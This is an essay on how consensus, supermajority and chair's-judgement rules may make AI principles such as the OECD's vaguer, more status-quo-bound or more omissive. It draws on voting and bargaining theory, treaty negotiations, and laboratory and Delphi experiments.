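# How supermajority and consensus rules shape the content of AI principles

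## What consensus rules are and what they might do to a text

AI principles are short public statements of how people should build and use artificial intelligence. One of the best-known sets comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which ministers revised in 2024, lists values that those who build or run AI systems should respect, including non-discrimination, equality and fairness. By December 2023, all 38 OECD members and eight other countries, including Brazil, Egypt and Singapore, had signed up, according to the Austrian Federal Chancellery.

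People who agree that a system should be fair can still disagree about what fairness requires. Some US courts use software that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. One legislature might require these scores to be calibrated, meaning that in every racial group, about 60% of the defendants who score 60% are arrested again. Another might require them to be balanced, meaning that defendants who are arrested again have the same average score in every group, and so do defendants who are not. Critics of COMPAS, a widely used tool, objected that its errors fell unevenly on Black and white defendants. Its defenders replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved that no set of scores can be both calibrated and balanced unless the groups have equal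 rearrest rates or the prediction is perfect.

A few lines of algebra show why. Let *b* be the share of a group with a new arrest, *x* the average score of members without one and *y* the average score of members with one. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to *b*, so (1 − *b*)*x* + *by* = *b*, which rearranges to *x*/(1 − *y*) = *b*/(1 − *b*). Balance makes *x* and *y* the same in both groups, so *b* must also be the same unless prediction is perfect (*x* = 0 and *y* = 1). For example, suppose that people fall into two bins, with true arrest rates of 60% and 20%, and that three quarters of group A but only one quarter of group B belong in the higher bin. With calibrated scores, people with no new arrest average 44% in group A and about 26% in group B.

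The two laws clash only if both govern the scores themselves. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes a tool that issues calibrated scores and, separately, high-risk or low-risk recommendations with equal error rates. Still, a government can sign the OECD principle and enact either law, or neither. In *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, Sequeira (July 2026) reported that a federal proposal in the United States, an OECD member, singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which the state had already repealed.

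Many groups adopt statements of AI principles only if nearly everyone agrees. This rule may shape the wording by giving participants a reason to prefer sentences that nobody needs to oppose.

### Who writes AI principles, and for what

At least 84 public and private initiatives had published AI principles by 2019, according to *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019). The writers include government committees in China and the European Union, companies such as Google, professional associations of engineers, and gatherings of experts such as the one behind the 2017 Asilomar principles, which used a 90% threshold. For the OECD's principles, an informal group of more than 50 experts from government, business, trade unions, civil society and academia met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. A committee of government delegates then turned the group's output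 into a draft, which ministers adopted in May 2019.

The resulting principles look alike. Khan, Badshah and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of AI*, reviewed 27 studies of AI ethics and found transparency in 17, privacy in 16, accountability in 15 and fairness in 14. The review also lists the vagueness of the principles among the main obstacles to using them.

Most principles serve as guidance. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), for example, discusses how a company's ethics board might have to decide whether releasing an easily misused model violates Google's principle "be socially beneficial". Some text is also used in law. According to the OECD, the European Union, the Council of Europe and the United States all use its definition of an AI system in legislation, regulatory frameworks or guidance. That definition is among the most exact passages in the OECD's document, so its use in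 law is little evidence of how the broader principles would fare there. Developers also use principles to train language models. A model compares or revises candidate answers according to written principles, and the preferred answers become training material. Where a principle is vague, the outcome depends on how the model interprets it.

### Four rules for deciding that a group agrees

Under **consensus without objection**, a text passes when no participant formally objects, so any participant can block it. This is a weaker requirement than unanimity. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) explains that a state can join a consensus while disliking parts of the text and putting its reservations on record. According to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, member states spend hours on every word before the General Assembly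 adopts a resolution this way.

The negotiation of the Arms Trade Treaty illustrates how much power a consensus rule gives objectors. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the final draft. Some delegations argued that the overwhelming support for it amounted to consensus, but the conference president ruled that it did not. Supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which can decide by vote, and it passed there by 154 to 3 with 23 abstentions. The change of rule allowed the treaty to pass, but delegates had already negotiated its wording under the threat of a veto, and any effect that threat had on the text remained.

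A **supermajority rule** adopts a statement only if the share of participants who support it reaches a threshold well above half, such as 75% or 90%. A lone objector can no longer block a statement, as they could under consensus, but a modest minority still can. With a 90% threshold, eleven participants out of a hundred are enough. A participant with no opinion helps a text pass when consensus means only that nobody objects, but hurts its chances when the threshold is a share of everyone present.

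A body's written rules don't always show which of these it uses in practice. Review conferences of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may decide matters of substance by a two-thirds vote if a 48-hour delay fails to produce consensus. Ebo and Prizeman report that the conferences have never done so, because most states think a final document without consensus would be politically weak.

A **threshold across opinion groups** requires support within each group as well as overall. Suppose one group has 80 people and another has 20. A statement backed by all of the larger group and half of the smaller one passes a 90% overall threshold but fails a rule that requires 75% in each group. Some public-input systems use a continuous version called group-aware consensus, which multiplies the groups' estimated rates of agreement.

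The last rule is a **chair's judgement of broad agreement**. Even in formal consensus, the presiding officer relies on a "subjective assessment of the sense of the meeting" before asking whether anyone objects, according to InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental treaties. Sometimes the chairs do not ask and instead publish their own account. The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance ended this way. It drew delegations from 163 countries to Geneva in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The two co-chairs issued an 18-page summary in September. A separate AI governance meeting in Geneva a year earlier also closed with a co-chairs' summary, *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025).

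### Where else these rules operate

AI principle-making is young and often leaves thin records. Three older practices use similar rules and document them better.

A Delphi study is a survey of chosen experts in several rounds. After each round, the organisers show participants the group's answers and let them revise their own. Items that reach a threshold, often around 75% agreement, enter the final list.

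Guideline panels turn medical evidence into recommendations for doctors, usually by discussion and a vote. Many use GRADE, a system that rates the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation. A panel can therefore agree to give a treatment only a weak recommendation.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the best-known example of governments approving a summary. Scientists write a long assessment, and governments then approve its short summary for policymakers line by line. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, credit this procedure with securing the support of 195 governments, but warn that it may affect what the summary emphasises or softens. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, says that when writing the assessment,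 the scientists seek reasoned agreement without votes and use fixed terms for degrees of likelihood where uncertainty remains.

### Three suspected effects

Wording is vague when it allows several incompatible courses of action. A general rule such as "never sell personal data" is not vague in this sense, because it rules out a great deal. The sign to look for is a specific commitment in a draft, such as a number, a deadline or a named duty, that is replaced by a looser phrase before adoption. Qualifiers are a common form of vagueness. In the OECD principles, some version of "appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of the art" accompanies the duties on safeguards, transparency and traceability. Mittelstadt attributes the abstraction of AI principles to the great diversity of stakeholders and interests, and argues that words such as "fairness" and "dignity" conceal political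 conflict. But a diverse group might also write vague text under majority rule, so this argument about who takes part does not by itself show that the adoption rule matters.

Status-quo wording repeats language or commitments already accepted elsewhere. A long match with an earlier text is a sign of it, especially where someone had proposed something new. Ebo and Prizeman describe how diplomats knowingly treat past consensus documents as a stock of "agreed language" and fall back on it when they cannot agree on anything more ambitious. The OECD's 2024 revision is a mild example, since the list of values in its fairness principle keeps every item from 2019, with some reordering and "autonomy" expanded to "autonomy of individuals". But the revision also added a passage on misinformation, so the members were able to agree on something new. Repeated wording is not necessarily vague, since a precise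 commitment can also be repeated.

Omission occurs when the final text leaves out an issue that participants had raised and disputed. The evidence for it is a proposal that appears in a draft, a transcript or a survey round, meets recorded opposition, and then disappears. Whether an issue is omitted can depend closely on the decision rule, as a 2018 conference on the illicit trade in small arms shows. Two states objected to paragraphs that mentioned ammunition. Under strict consensus, the other states would have had to drop the paragraphs or lose the document. Instead, they broke with long practice, voted on the disputed paragraphs, and then adopted the whole document by 98 votes to none.

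### What else could explain the same text

Bland or familiar wording can have other causes, and evidence against consensus rules has to exclude them.

The participants may really have agreed. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) points out that people with different religions or philosophies can endorse the same principle for different reasons. Such agreement is still real. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021), a comparison of Chinese and European AI principles, argues instead that ethics is by nature not consensual and that similar lists encourage readers to presume an agreement that may not exist. In a particular case, collecting private ratings before any discussion or asking the signatories to apply the principle to the same examples would help to decide between these views. If they disagreed about whether the risk scores were fair, for example, that would show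 they had agreed mostly on the word "fairness".

Agreement may also reflect who was invited, since organisers who invite like-minded people will get agreement under any rule. The UN's committee on atomic radiation has 31 member states, and Velasco and colleagues note that perspectives from the global North dominated bodies like it. To check for this kind of selection, readers need at least a list of members, and ideally also a list of those who declined or left.

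Power can also produce the result, because if a text is useless without the cooperation of a few strong members, others will give way to them whatever the voting rule. Ebo and Prizeman make this point about states with nuclear weapons, whose dissent could leave a disarmament commitment impossible to carry out. In 2017, other states turned to voting and adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons by 122 votes to 1, with 1 abstention, but no state with nuclear weapons took part in the negotiations. Looking at weak members is one way to separate the effect of power from that of the rule. If weak members can also get sentences removed by objecting, but only where each member has a veto, the rule is the better explanation.

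Finally, the drafters may have wanted a general text from the start. If the first draft was as general as the final one, negotiation did not cause the generality. The OECD describes its recommendation as an attempt at a standard "flexible enough to stand the test of time", a sensible aim for a technology that changes quickly. *How to design an AI ethics board* calls company principles "necessarily vague" and leaves their interpretation to a later body.

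### Why the final text is not enough

The UN dialogue of 2026 shows how hard it is to tell from a text whether a consensus rule shaped it. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the co-chairs' four areas of "emerging convergence", which include the statement that "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone." The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that universal participation gives the forum its legitimacy but makes it hard to get past the lowest common denominator. That may be right, but the co-chairs' statement would read the same if every delegation sincerely believed it, if the co-chairs had left out sharper proposals, or if they had never intended more than a broad survey of views.

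Drafts can show whether a more specific version existed and when it was removed. Vote counts or ratings show how many people opposed it, and so whether it would have passed at a lower threshold. Rejected items are the only direct evidence of omission, because readers cannot tell from the final text that an issue was dropped.

These records also have gaps. Delegations that share an unpopular view can "hide behind" the one that speaks up, in Ebo and Prizeman's phrase, so a single formal objection may reflect the views of many delegations. A participant who expects a veto may never propose a sentence, which makes even the first draft cautious. Some negotiations also produce no adopted text to compare with earlier drafts. The 2006 small-arms conference ended without an outcome document after disputes over civilian possession and transfers to armed groups outside state control. A study of adopted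 texts alone would miss that failure, even though blocking a text is the most drastic effect a consensus rule can have on it.

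## What voting and bargaining theory predicts

In real negotiations, researchers can rarely observe what the same negotiators would have written under a different voting rule. They can make that comparison in a theoretical model by holding the negotiators' views fixed and changing only the number of votes a text needs to pass.

### Why existing text survives

Suppose nine committee members must decide how much a statement should restrict police use of facial recognition, on a scale from 0 (no restriction) to 100 (a complete ban). Their ideal points are 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90, and each member prefers whichever of two texts is closer to their own ideal. The existing text stays unless enough members vote to replace it.

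Suppose nine members prefer different levels of strictness, spaced evenly from 10 to 90, and a text stays in place unless enough of them agree to change it. Under simple majority, five votes are enough. Only a text at 50 is safe, because four members want something stricter and four want something looser. If the text is at 55, for example, the five members from 10 to 50 can move it to 54. If eight of the nine must agree, any text from 20 to 80 is safe. A text at 20 survives even though seven members want a stricter one, because the members at 10 and 20 do not. Under unanimity, any text from 10 to 90 is safe, since a move in either direction makes at least one member worse off.

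Let the ideal points of *n* members be *x*₁ ≤ … ≤ *x*ₙ, and let a change need *k* votes, where *k* is more than half of *n*. A stricter text can pass only if at least *k* ideal points lie above the status quo *s*, and a looser one only if at least *k* lie below it. The status quo is therefore safe exactly when *x*ₙ₋ₖ₊₁ ≤ *s* ≤ *x*ₖ. Cardona and Ponsatí (2008), in *Bargaining one-dimensional policies and the efficiency of super majority rules*, call the members at the two ends of this interval the boundary players. In a large group with evenly spread views, a 75% threshold protects the middle half of the range, and a 90% threshold protects the middle four fifths. If the members already nearly agree, the interval is narrow under any rule.

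The threshold also limits how far a change can go. If the existing text is at 0, the member at 10 will accept a replacement up to 20, because 20 is as far from 10 as 0 is. The member at 20 will accept a replacement up to 40, and so on.

| Votes needed | Existing texts that are safe | Strictest text that can replace one at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | only 50 | 100 |
| 7 of 9 | 30 to 70 | 60 |
| 8 of 9 | 20 to 80 | 40 |
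| 9 of 9 | 10 to 90 | 20 |

Kline (2014) found that under supermajority rules, the possible outcomes depend on the location of the status quo even in a more elaborate procedure, in which members vote strategically on a series of amendments. This dependence does not arise under simple majority.

The model is about commitments, which a committee can leave unchanged either by adopting nothing or by adopting a new document that repeats the old ones. The new document is more likely when members want to show that they agreed on something.

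### When there is no earlier text, or one member controls the draft

A group that writes the first statement on a subject may still have a status quo. If every police force can do as it likes when the group fails to agree, having no text is much like having a text at 0, and the last column of the table applies.

The prediction changes if every member would rather have any text on the scale than none. Cardona and Ponsatí model this case by having a randomly chosen member make a proposal and the others vote on it, with a rejection delaying agreement for everyone. When ideal points are symmetrical, as they are in the nine-member committee, a higher threshold pulls proposals towards the middle, because the proposer has to satisfy members further out on the opposite side. If the members are very patient, the outcome is close to the midpoint under every threshold. In a lopsided group, the threshold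 can also shift the outcome away from the median member's ideal. So without a fallback, a strict rule favours moderate text over old text. Cardona and Ponsatí note that the first proposal always passes in their model, which is unrealistic. They suggest that real negotiations seem more likely to fail when a larger majority is required.

Control of the draft can matter as much as the threshold. Suppose the existing text is at 0 and a chair whose ideal point is 70 can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the chair needs five votes, an offer of 70 passes. If the chair needs eight, the highest offer that can pass is 40, and under unanimity it is 20. A high threshold thus protects the other members from the drafter. *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals* (2014) points out that earlier research on voters with different information treated the proposal as fixed, and so missed that a proposer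 who needs every vote may have to make a more attractive offer.

A chair who likes the existing text, however, can protect it under any rule by offering no alternative. Old wording may therefore survive in a final document because the chair chose not to propose a change.

### Why general clauses pass more easily

Suppose that 95% of participants accept a general clause, such as "AI systems should be fair", and that 90% accept each of three specifications: a bias test before release, a yearly audit and a right of appeal. Suppose also that these opinions are independent and that people support a statement combining all four only if they accept every part. Support for the combined statement is then 0.95 × 0.9³, or about 69%. It fails under a 75% threshold, although the general clause and each specification would pass in separate votes.

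Opinions on related details are rarely independent, since someone who dislikes audits may well dislike appeals too. Suppose that 5 of 100 participants reject a general clause and 10 reject each of three specifications. If the same ten people object to every specification, and the five are among them, 90 participants support the full statement. If all the objections come from different people, support falls to 65. If the objections are independent, support is about 69%, close to the bottom of this range. Adding details therefore reduces support only slightly when the same people oppose them all, but much more when different people oppose each one.

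Sometimes specific versions of a principle are incompatible. If everyone in a group accepts fairness, but 60% insist on calibrated risk scores and 40% on balanced ones, a simple majority can adopt calibration. Under a 75% threshold, neither version passes, and the group can adopt only the word "fair". The group's views are the same under both rules, so the higher threshold causes the vagueness.

Under consensus without objection, group size also matters. If each of 50 members has an independent 1% chance of objecting to a detail, the detail has about a 60% chance of surviving. The chance that five such details all survive is about 8%.

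These calculations assume that adding detail can only lose votes, which is not always true. Some participants may reject a general commitment to fairness as empty but accept one that requires an audit. Others may accept a clause they dislike to get one they want.

### The law of the least ambitious programme

In a 1980 book on fisheries in the North-East Atlantic, the political scientist Arild Underdal proposed a "law" about agreements between states. If every important party has to consent, and each judges a measure purely "on its own merits", they will agree only to what the least enthusiastic party accepts. If the nine-member committee starts from no restriction, that party is the member at 10, who accepts nothing stricter than 20.

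The phrase "on its own merits" excludes deals in which a reluctant party receives a payment or a concession on another issue. Underdal acknowledged that such deals, and political pressure, can change a party's position. Hovi and Sprinz (2006), in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, give the example of a European directive on large combustion plants, which governments negotiated under unanimity in the 1980s. Other governments isolated the United Kingdom, the least ambitious member, by compensating its allies, and it eventually made concessions.

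Underdal added in 1998 that only parties whose participation is indispensable have a real veto. For instance, the United States repudiated the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, and the treaty entered into force without it. Letting a reluctant party opt out can keep a text ambitious, but the text then covers fewer parties. Victor (2006), in *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, goes further and recommends limiting key climate agreements to the most important countries. Writers of AI principles could do the same, but their text would then be weaker evidence of what the wider world accepts.

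Hovi and Sprinz set out four limits to the law, the first being that many international bodies can decide by vote. This limit may matter less than written rules suggest. In a database of environmental agreements they cite, unanimity and consensus account for 47% of the formal decision rules but 79% of those used in practice.

Their second limit concerns what happens if the parties fail to agree. Underdal assumed that each state would then act alone, but often an existing arrangement continues, and a veto protects it, however ambitious it is. For example, any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have vetoed the sanctions on Iraq in 1990 and, once they were in force, could veto their removal.

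A third consequence is that unanimity sometimes defeats the least ambitious proposal. At the 1996–97 conference on the European Union's treaties, the United Kingdom proposed curbs on the European Court of Justice, and the unanimity requirement helped to stop them. So removing a strong clause from an agreed set of AI principles should be as hard as adding one. The OECD's 2024 revision fits this prediction because it kept every value in the 2019 fairness principle, but the result would have been the same if no member had wanted to remove one.

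The last limit is the order of voting, which can lead two groups with the same members and the same unanimity rule to adopt different texts. Suppose that two states both prefer either of two reforms to no reform, but one favours the stronger version and the other the weaker. If they vote on the stronger version first, the second state can safely veto it, knowing that the first will then accept the weaker one. If they vote in the opposite order, the stronger version wins for the same reason.

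### How trading can lengthen a text

If members can trade, a strict rule may add material to a text. Suppose three members each have a favourite clause that gives its sponsor 5 points and takes 2 points from each of the others. Under unanimity, each clause fails on its own because two members would lose points. Together, the three clauses give each member 5 − 2 − 2 = 1 point, so all three accept the package.

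Under simple majority, two members can pass their own clauses without the third member's vote. Each of them gains 3 points, and the excluded member loses 4. Unanimity produces a text with three clauses instead of two because every member has to receive something, but no clause in either text needs to be vague.

Such trades require members to care most about different things, and they also depend on procedure. Members of a conference that approves a whole document at the end have a reason to bargain across clauses. Participants who rate each item separately and privately, as in a typical Delphi study, have little opportunity to do so. High thresholds should therefore produce short lists when people judge items one by one, but may produce long documents when delegates negotiate a package.

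### The case for high thresholds

One argument for a demanding rule is that it protects minorities. In a group of 100, a simple majority lets 51 people adopt a principle that seriously harms the other 49, while a 90% threshold would let those 49 block it. But the rule protects only people whom change would hurt. In the committee with a text at 20 and a threshold of eight votes, the member at 90 is also in a minority, and the threshold leaves that member with a text that seven of the nine want to tighten.

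A threshold also counts objections without regard to how serious they are or whether the objectors have anything in common. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies how to decide which of several options a society should consent to when people both rank the options and mark the ones they find acceptable. It proves that approval thresholds are the only rules that meet four conditions: they judge each option independently of the others, treat voters alike, treat identically valued options alike, and never penalise an option for gaining an approval. Under these rules, a group too small to block an option by numbers has no protection, however strongly it objects.

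Their alternative gives each group a veto in proportion to its size. A group that makes up 20% of voters can block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and prefer more than 80% of the options to it. Used alone, this rule can approve options that hardly anyone supports if the opponents are too divided to block them. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend a version in which a group's power also depends on how many people approve of the option. A majority can then block any option, and a united minority of *s* people out of *n* can always exclude a share *s*/(*n* − *s*) of the options. For 20 people out of 100, that is a quarter.

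Dong and colleagues tested the rules on 319 cases in which people had ranked four AI answers to an ethical prompt and could flag answers as unacceptable. In 50 cases, a simple-majority threshold approved an answer that the proportional veto would have blocked. The proportional veto approved an answer that fewer than half the voters supported in 52 cases. The combined rule avoided both problems. The analysis assumes that people report their views truthfully, and it is still unknown whether an equally natural rule exists for a two-thirds threshold.

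Stability is another reason to require more than half. Suppose three equal blocs rank three texts A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of the members prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so whichever text is adopted, a simple majority can vote to replace it. A threshold above two thirds prevents this cycle because no text has enough support to replace another.

A voting threshold well below unanimity may be enough to make a text stable. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) gives conditions under which no alternative can win 64% of the vote against the average member's favourite outcome. In a simple case, members want the text closest to their ideal point, and the ideal points are spread evenly over a region without gaps or dents. A proposal to move away from the average then attracts only the members on one side of a straight cut through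 the region. If members disagree along *d* dimensions, that side holds at most 1 − (*d*/(*d* + 1))^*d* of them. This maximum is one half for one dimension and five ninths for two, and it never exceeds about 63.2%.

The result assumes that opinion has no sharp divisions. If the members form three equal clusters at the corners of a triangle, a move from the centre towards any side pleases two clusters, or 67% of the members. Even where the conditions hold, they justify a threshold of 64%, far below the 90% that the Asilomar organisers used.

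High thresholds may also make a group search longer for a good proposal. *Bargaining over Randomly Generated Offers* (Compte and Jehiel, 2004) models a group that considers randomly generated proposals one at a time until enough members accept one. Members compare each proposal with what they expect to get by waiting, and waiting reduces the value of any agreement. A stricter rule screens out proposals that waste much of the possible benefit or ignore some members, but the group takes longer to find an acceptable one.

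The balance between these effects can make a rule just short of unanimity the best choice. Suppose four members are dividing a benefit, some proposals waste part of it, and each round of waiting reduces its value by only 0.01%. By Compte and Jehiel's formulas, the group loses about 11% of the possible benefit if two members must agree, 5% if three must, and about a sixth if all four must. Roughly four fifths of the loss under unanimity comes from the long search for a proposal everyone will accept, and the rest from waste in that proposal. If members were patient enough, the group would lose least under unanimity.

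The case is weaker for large groups. *On the Optimal Majority Rule* (Compte and Jehiel, 2010) treats each member's benefit as a common part plus a personal part that averages zero. When the group is large and patient, the best threshold equals the share of members whose personal part is positive. Unanimity is never best in this model. If gains and losses are symmetrical, the share is one half and simple majority is best. If a typical proposal leaves 80% of members slightly above the average benefit and the other 20% well below it, the best threshold is 80%.

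In *Super-Majorites, One-Dimensional Policies, and Social Surplus* (2014), Cardona and Ponsatí find a similar division for texts that vary along one dimension. Simple majority maximises the total benefit if each member's loss grows in proportion to the text's distance from that member's ideal. If each further step away hurts more than the last, a supermajority does better. The best threshold therefore depends on how much a bad text would hurt the people it hurts most, which cannot be learned from members' votes alone. The models also rely on the assumption that people correctly calculate the value of waiting, which researchers can check in laboratory tests of voting rules.

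### Agreeing without agreeing on the reasons

If only a general text can pass, leaving deeper questions out of it may have some value. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, observes that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. One person might want chatbots to identify themselves as machines out of respect for autonomy, and another to prevent fraud. They can support the same rule and leave both reasons out. Sunstein sees this practice as a source of social stability and a way for people with different beliefs to show each other respect.

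Sunstein defends leaving out reasons, but his defence does not automatically extend to leaving out specifics. In his account, people who disagree about an abstraction move to something more particular, whereas the drafters of AI principles often move the other way. But in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) also describes agreements on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech", which he considers crucial to making constitutions. Most AI principles resemble these agreements, but courts usually decide what a constitution's phrases require, and many sets of AI principles have no equivalent.

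Some AI policy researchers concentrate on present harms such as biased algorithms, and others on the long-term dangers of much more capable systems. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) argue that the two groups can support the same policies for different reasons. For example, both might want researchers to take more care before publishing work that others could misuse, one group to protect vulnerable people from abuse now and the other to reduce later risks from advanced AI. Stix and Maas recommend such agreements where a problem is urgent and the underlying disagreement is unlikely to end soon.

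The main objection to such an agreement is that it only postpones the dispute. Stix and Maas accept much of this. They call the agreement a "stopgap" and warn that it may break down without notice when a new question exposes the underlying differences. It may also end a discussion that would have led both sides to prefer another policy. They contrast a certification scheme with named safety tests, which they consider a real agreement on policy, with a statement that developers "should ensure responsible AI development". They think such a statement discourages open debate about principles without settling what anyone must do.

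Postponing a decision can be sensible if better evidence is on the way, or if a later body will have the knowledge and authority to decide. When an agreement names no such body, whoever applies the text decides, and that may be a company with an interest in the answer.

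## Controlled experiments on agreement rules and feedback

Researchers can test the predictions of voting theory by giving similar groups the same task under different rules. Most such experiments measure votes, shares of money or ratings rather than text. They are still relevant to what groups write, because an adoption rule affects a text by changing how people vote, bargain and revise their opinions.

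### Voting against one's own information

In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) had groups of three or six people vote, like a jury, on which of two answers was right. Each person had private information about the answer. The researchers varied group size, whether "conviction" needed a majority or every vote, and whether members deliberated first. Under unanimity, a large fraction of people voted to convict even when their own information pointed to innocence.

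This behaviour can be rational. Suppose three jurors each have a clue that is right 70% of the time, guilt and innocence are equally likely at the outset, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Under unanimity, a juror whose clue points to innocence can change the verdict only if the other two vote to convict. If those two are voting honestly, both their clues point to guilt. Two clues for guilt and one for innocence make guilt 70% likely, so the juror does better by voting to convict.

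If every juror voted to convict regardless of their clue, the votes would carry no information. In the symmetric equilibrium, jurors with an innocent clue vote to convict about 31% of the time. An innocent defendant then has a 14% chance of conviction, compared with less than 3% if all three jurors voted according to their clues.

A unanimous vote for a set of principles may therefore conceal private doubts. One reason, from the jury model, is that doubters assume the others know something they don't. This reason applies better to factual questions, such as whether a safety test works, than to disputes about values.

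Discussion may reduce the effect of voting rules on group decisions. *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) compared simple majority, a two-thirds majority and unanimity in groups whose members' interests ranged from shared to conflicting. When members could not communicate, the rules led to significantly different decisions, much as theory predicts. Allowing communication significantly reduced these differences and led to more efficient decisions under every rule.

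Most groups that write AI principles talk, so models of silent voters may overstate the effect of the threshold. But the laboratory groups could only choose between fixed options, while people in a drafting group can also use discussion to find a looser sentence that everyone will accept.

### Bargaining when everyone has a veto

In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* (2013), Miller and Vanberg studied people with directly opposed interests. They had 48 Oxford students divide £20 in groups of three, half of them under majority rule and half under unanimity. Each member proposed a division, all three voted on every proposal, and the computer picked one proposal at random to count. If that proposal failed, the money shrank by 10% and the group tried again. The students played 15 times for money, with new partners each time.

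In theory, a player who turns down an offer can expect, on average, a third of the remaining 90%, or 30% of the current sum. The proposer should therefore offer 30% to each player whose vote is needed and keep the rest. The predicted split is 70-30-0 under majority rule and 40-30-30 under unanimity, and the first proposal should pass under both rules.

The students' proposals differed in roughly the predicted direction. Under unanimity, 99% of proposers asked for 31% to 40% for themselves. Under majority rule, more than three quarters of the proposals in the last ten games gave one member nothing, although proposers were more generous to their partner than theory predicts. This fits the idea that a group has to include something for everyone when each member has a veto.

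The difference took time to appear. In the first game under majority rule, about half of the proposals were equal three-way splits, but fewer than 15% were in each of the last ten games. Students apparently began with a norm of fairness and learned that they could leave someone out. Newcomers writing a single set of principles may behave more like the students did in the first game than in the last. If so, the voting rule would affect their text less than it affects one written by professional negotiators.

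Contrary to the theory, many first proposals failed. Under majority rule 87% passed, compared with 70% under unanimity. Part of this gap arises because three people are less likely to agree than two. But recipients were also more likely to reject offers at the predicted level of about 30% under unanimity, doing so 64% of the time, compared with 48% under majority rule. For more generous offers, the rule made no difference.

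Miller and Vanberg suggest that people who reject an offer under majority rule risk getting nothing in the next one, whereas a veto removes that risk. But holding out earned little. In the 22 cases where someone under unanimity voted against the proposal that counted, the average rejected offer was 28% of the total and the next was 32%. The total had shrunk from £20 to £18, so the average offer rose only from about £5.60 to £5.76.

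The evidence for the gap in passage rates is moderate. The gap was significant at the 5% level, but the test treated votes as independent although the same people voted many times, and Miller and Vanberg warn that this may exaggerate the significance. Their follow-up, *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (2014), strengthens the case because it again found more delay under unanimity, in both small and large groups. Larger groups were slower under both rules, but unanimity added no more delay in them than in small groups. It would have added more if each member objected independently with a fixed probability, but proposers can adapt their offers to the number of vetoes they face.

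The students could not talk to each other. *Legislative bargaining with costly communication* describes another experiment, in which participants could talk before anyone made a proposal, but each second of talk raised the chance that the game would end with a poor result. Groups talked longer under unanimity. This is compatible with Goeree and Yariv's result, since groups can reach similar decisions under two rules and still take longer under one.

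Delay cost everyone money in the £20 game, but when a group negotiates AI principles, it may suit a member who prefers the status quo. That member would have a stronger reason to hold out than any of the Oxford students had.

### How a group's ratings change its members' ratings

Delphi organisers show participants the group's answers to make them reconsider, but this feedback may also put pressure on them to conform.

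In *Consensus in the Delphi method*, Barrios, Guilera and colleagues (2020) examined five Delphi studies in which 628 mental health professionals completed all three rounds. Participants judged whether each of 160 or more aspects of a person's functioning was relevant to assessing or treating schizophrenia. Before the last round, they saw the percentage of the panel that had called each item relevant and their own earlier answer.

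Items that at least 75% had called relevant tended to gain support in the last round, and items below 75% tended to lose it. The odds of gaining support were about 15 times as high for items at or above the 75% threshold as for those below it. Still, 89% of individual answers stayed the same, so most of the final agreement existed before anyone saw the feedback.

Barrios and colleagues describe the losses of support below 75% as a shift against the group, which can be misleading. If 40% of a panel call an item relevant, a panelist who switches to "not relevant" lowers its support but joins the majority. Barrios and colleagues themselves classed 13.7% of answers below the 75% line as changes in agreement with the group, and 6.2% as changes against it.

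Every participant saw real percentages, and no comparison panel answered again without them, so this was not a randomised experiment. People also change their answers for no particular reason. In *Comparison of different rating scales for the use in Delphi studies* (Lange, Kopkow and colleagues, 2020), patients awaiting a knee replacement rated the same treatment goals twice within two weeks, with no feedback in between. On a three-point scale, 11.5% of the ratings changed, close to the 11.2% of yes-or-no answers that changed in the schizophrenia studies.

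But random changes would pull every item towards 50%. If a tenth of a panel flips at random, an item with 65% support falls to 62% and one with 90% support falls to 82%. Random changes could explain some of the losses between 50% and 75%, but not the gains above 75%. Feedback is a more likely cause of those gains, though participants may also have been following instructions. The organisers had asked for a final list as short as practical, which gave people a reason to drop items with weak support.

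If feedback does have this effect, a disputed item that starts just below the threshold will tend to fall further below it. In the last round, the panel will then look more divided on that item than it was at first, and more united on the items that pass. Ratings from before the feedback better reflect what the experts thought on their own.

The form of the feedback may matter too. Barrios and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Rowe and Wright, in which people changed their opinions less after reading others' reasons than after seeing only statistics. This counts somewhat against the view that Delphi participants change their opinions because they learn from the group, since reasons contain more to learn from than a median does.

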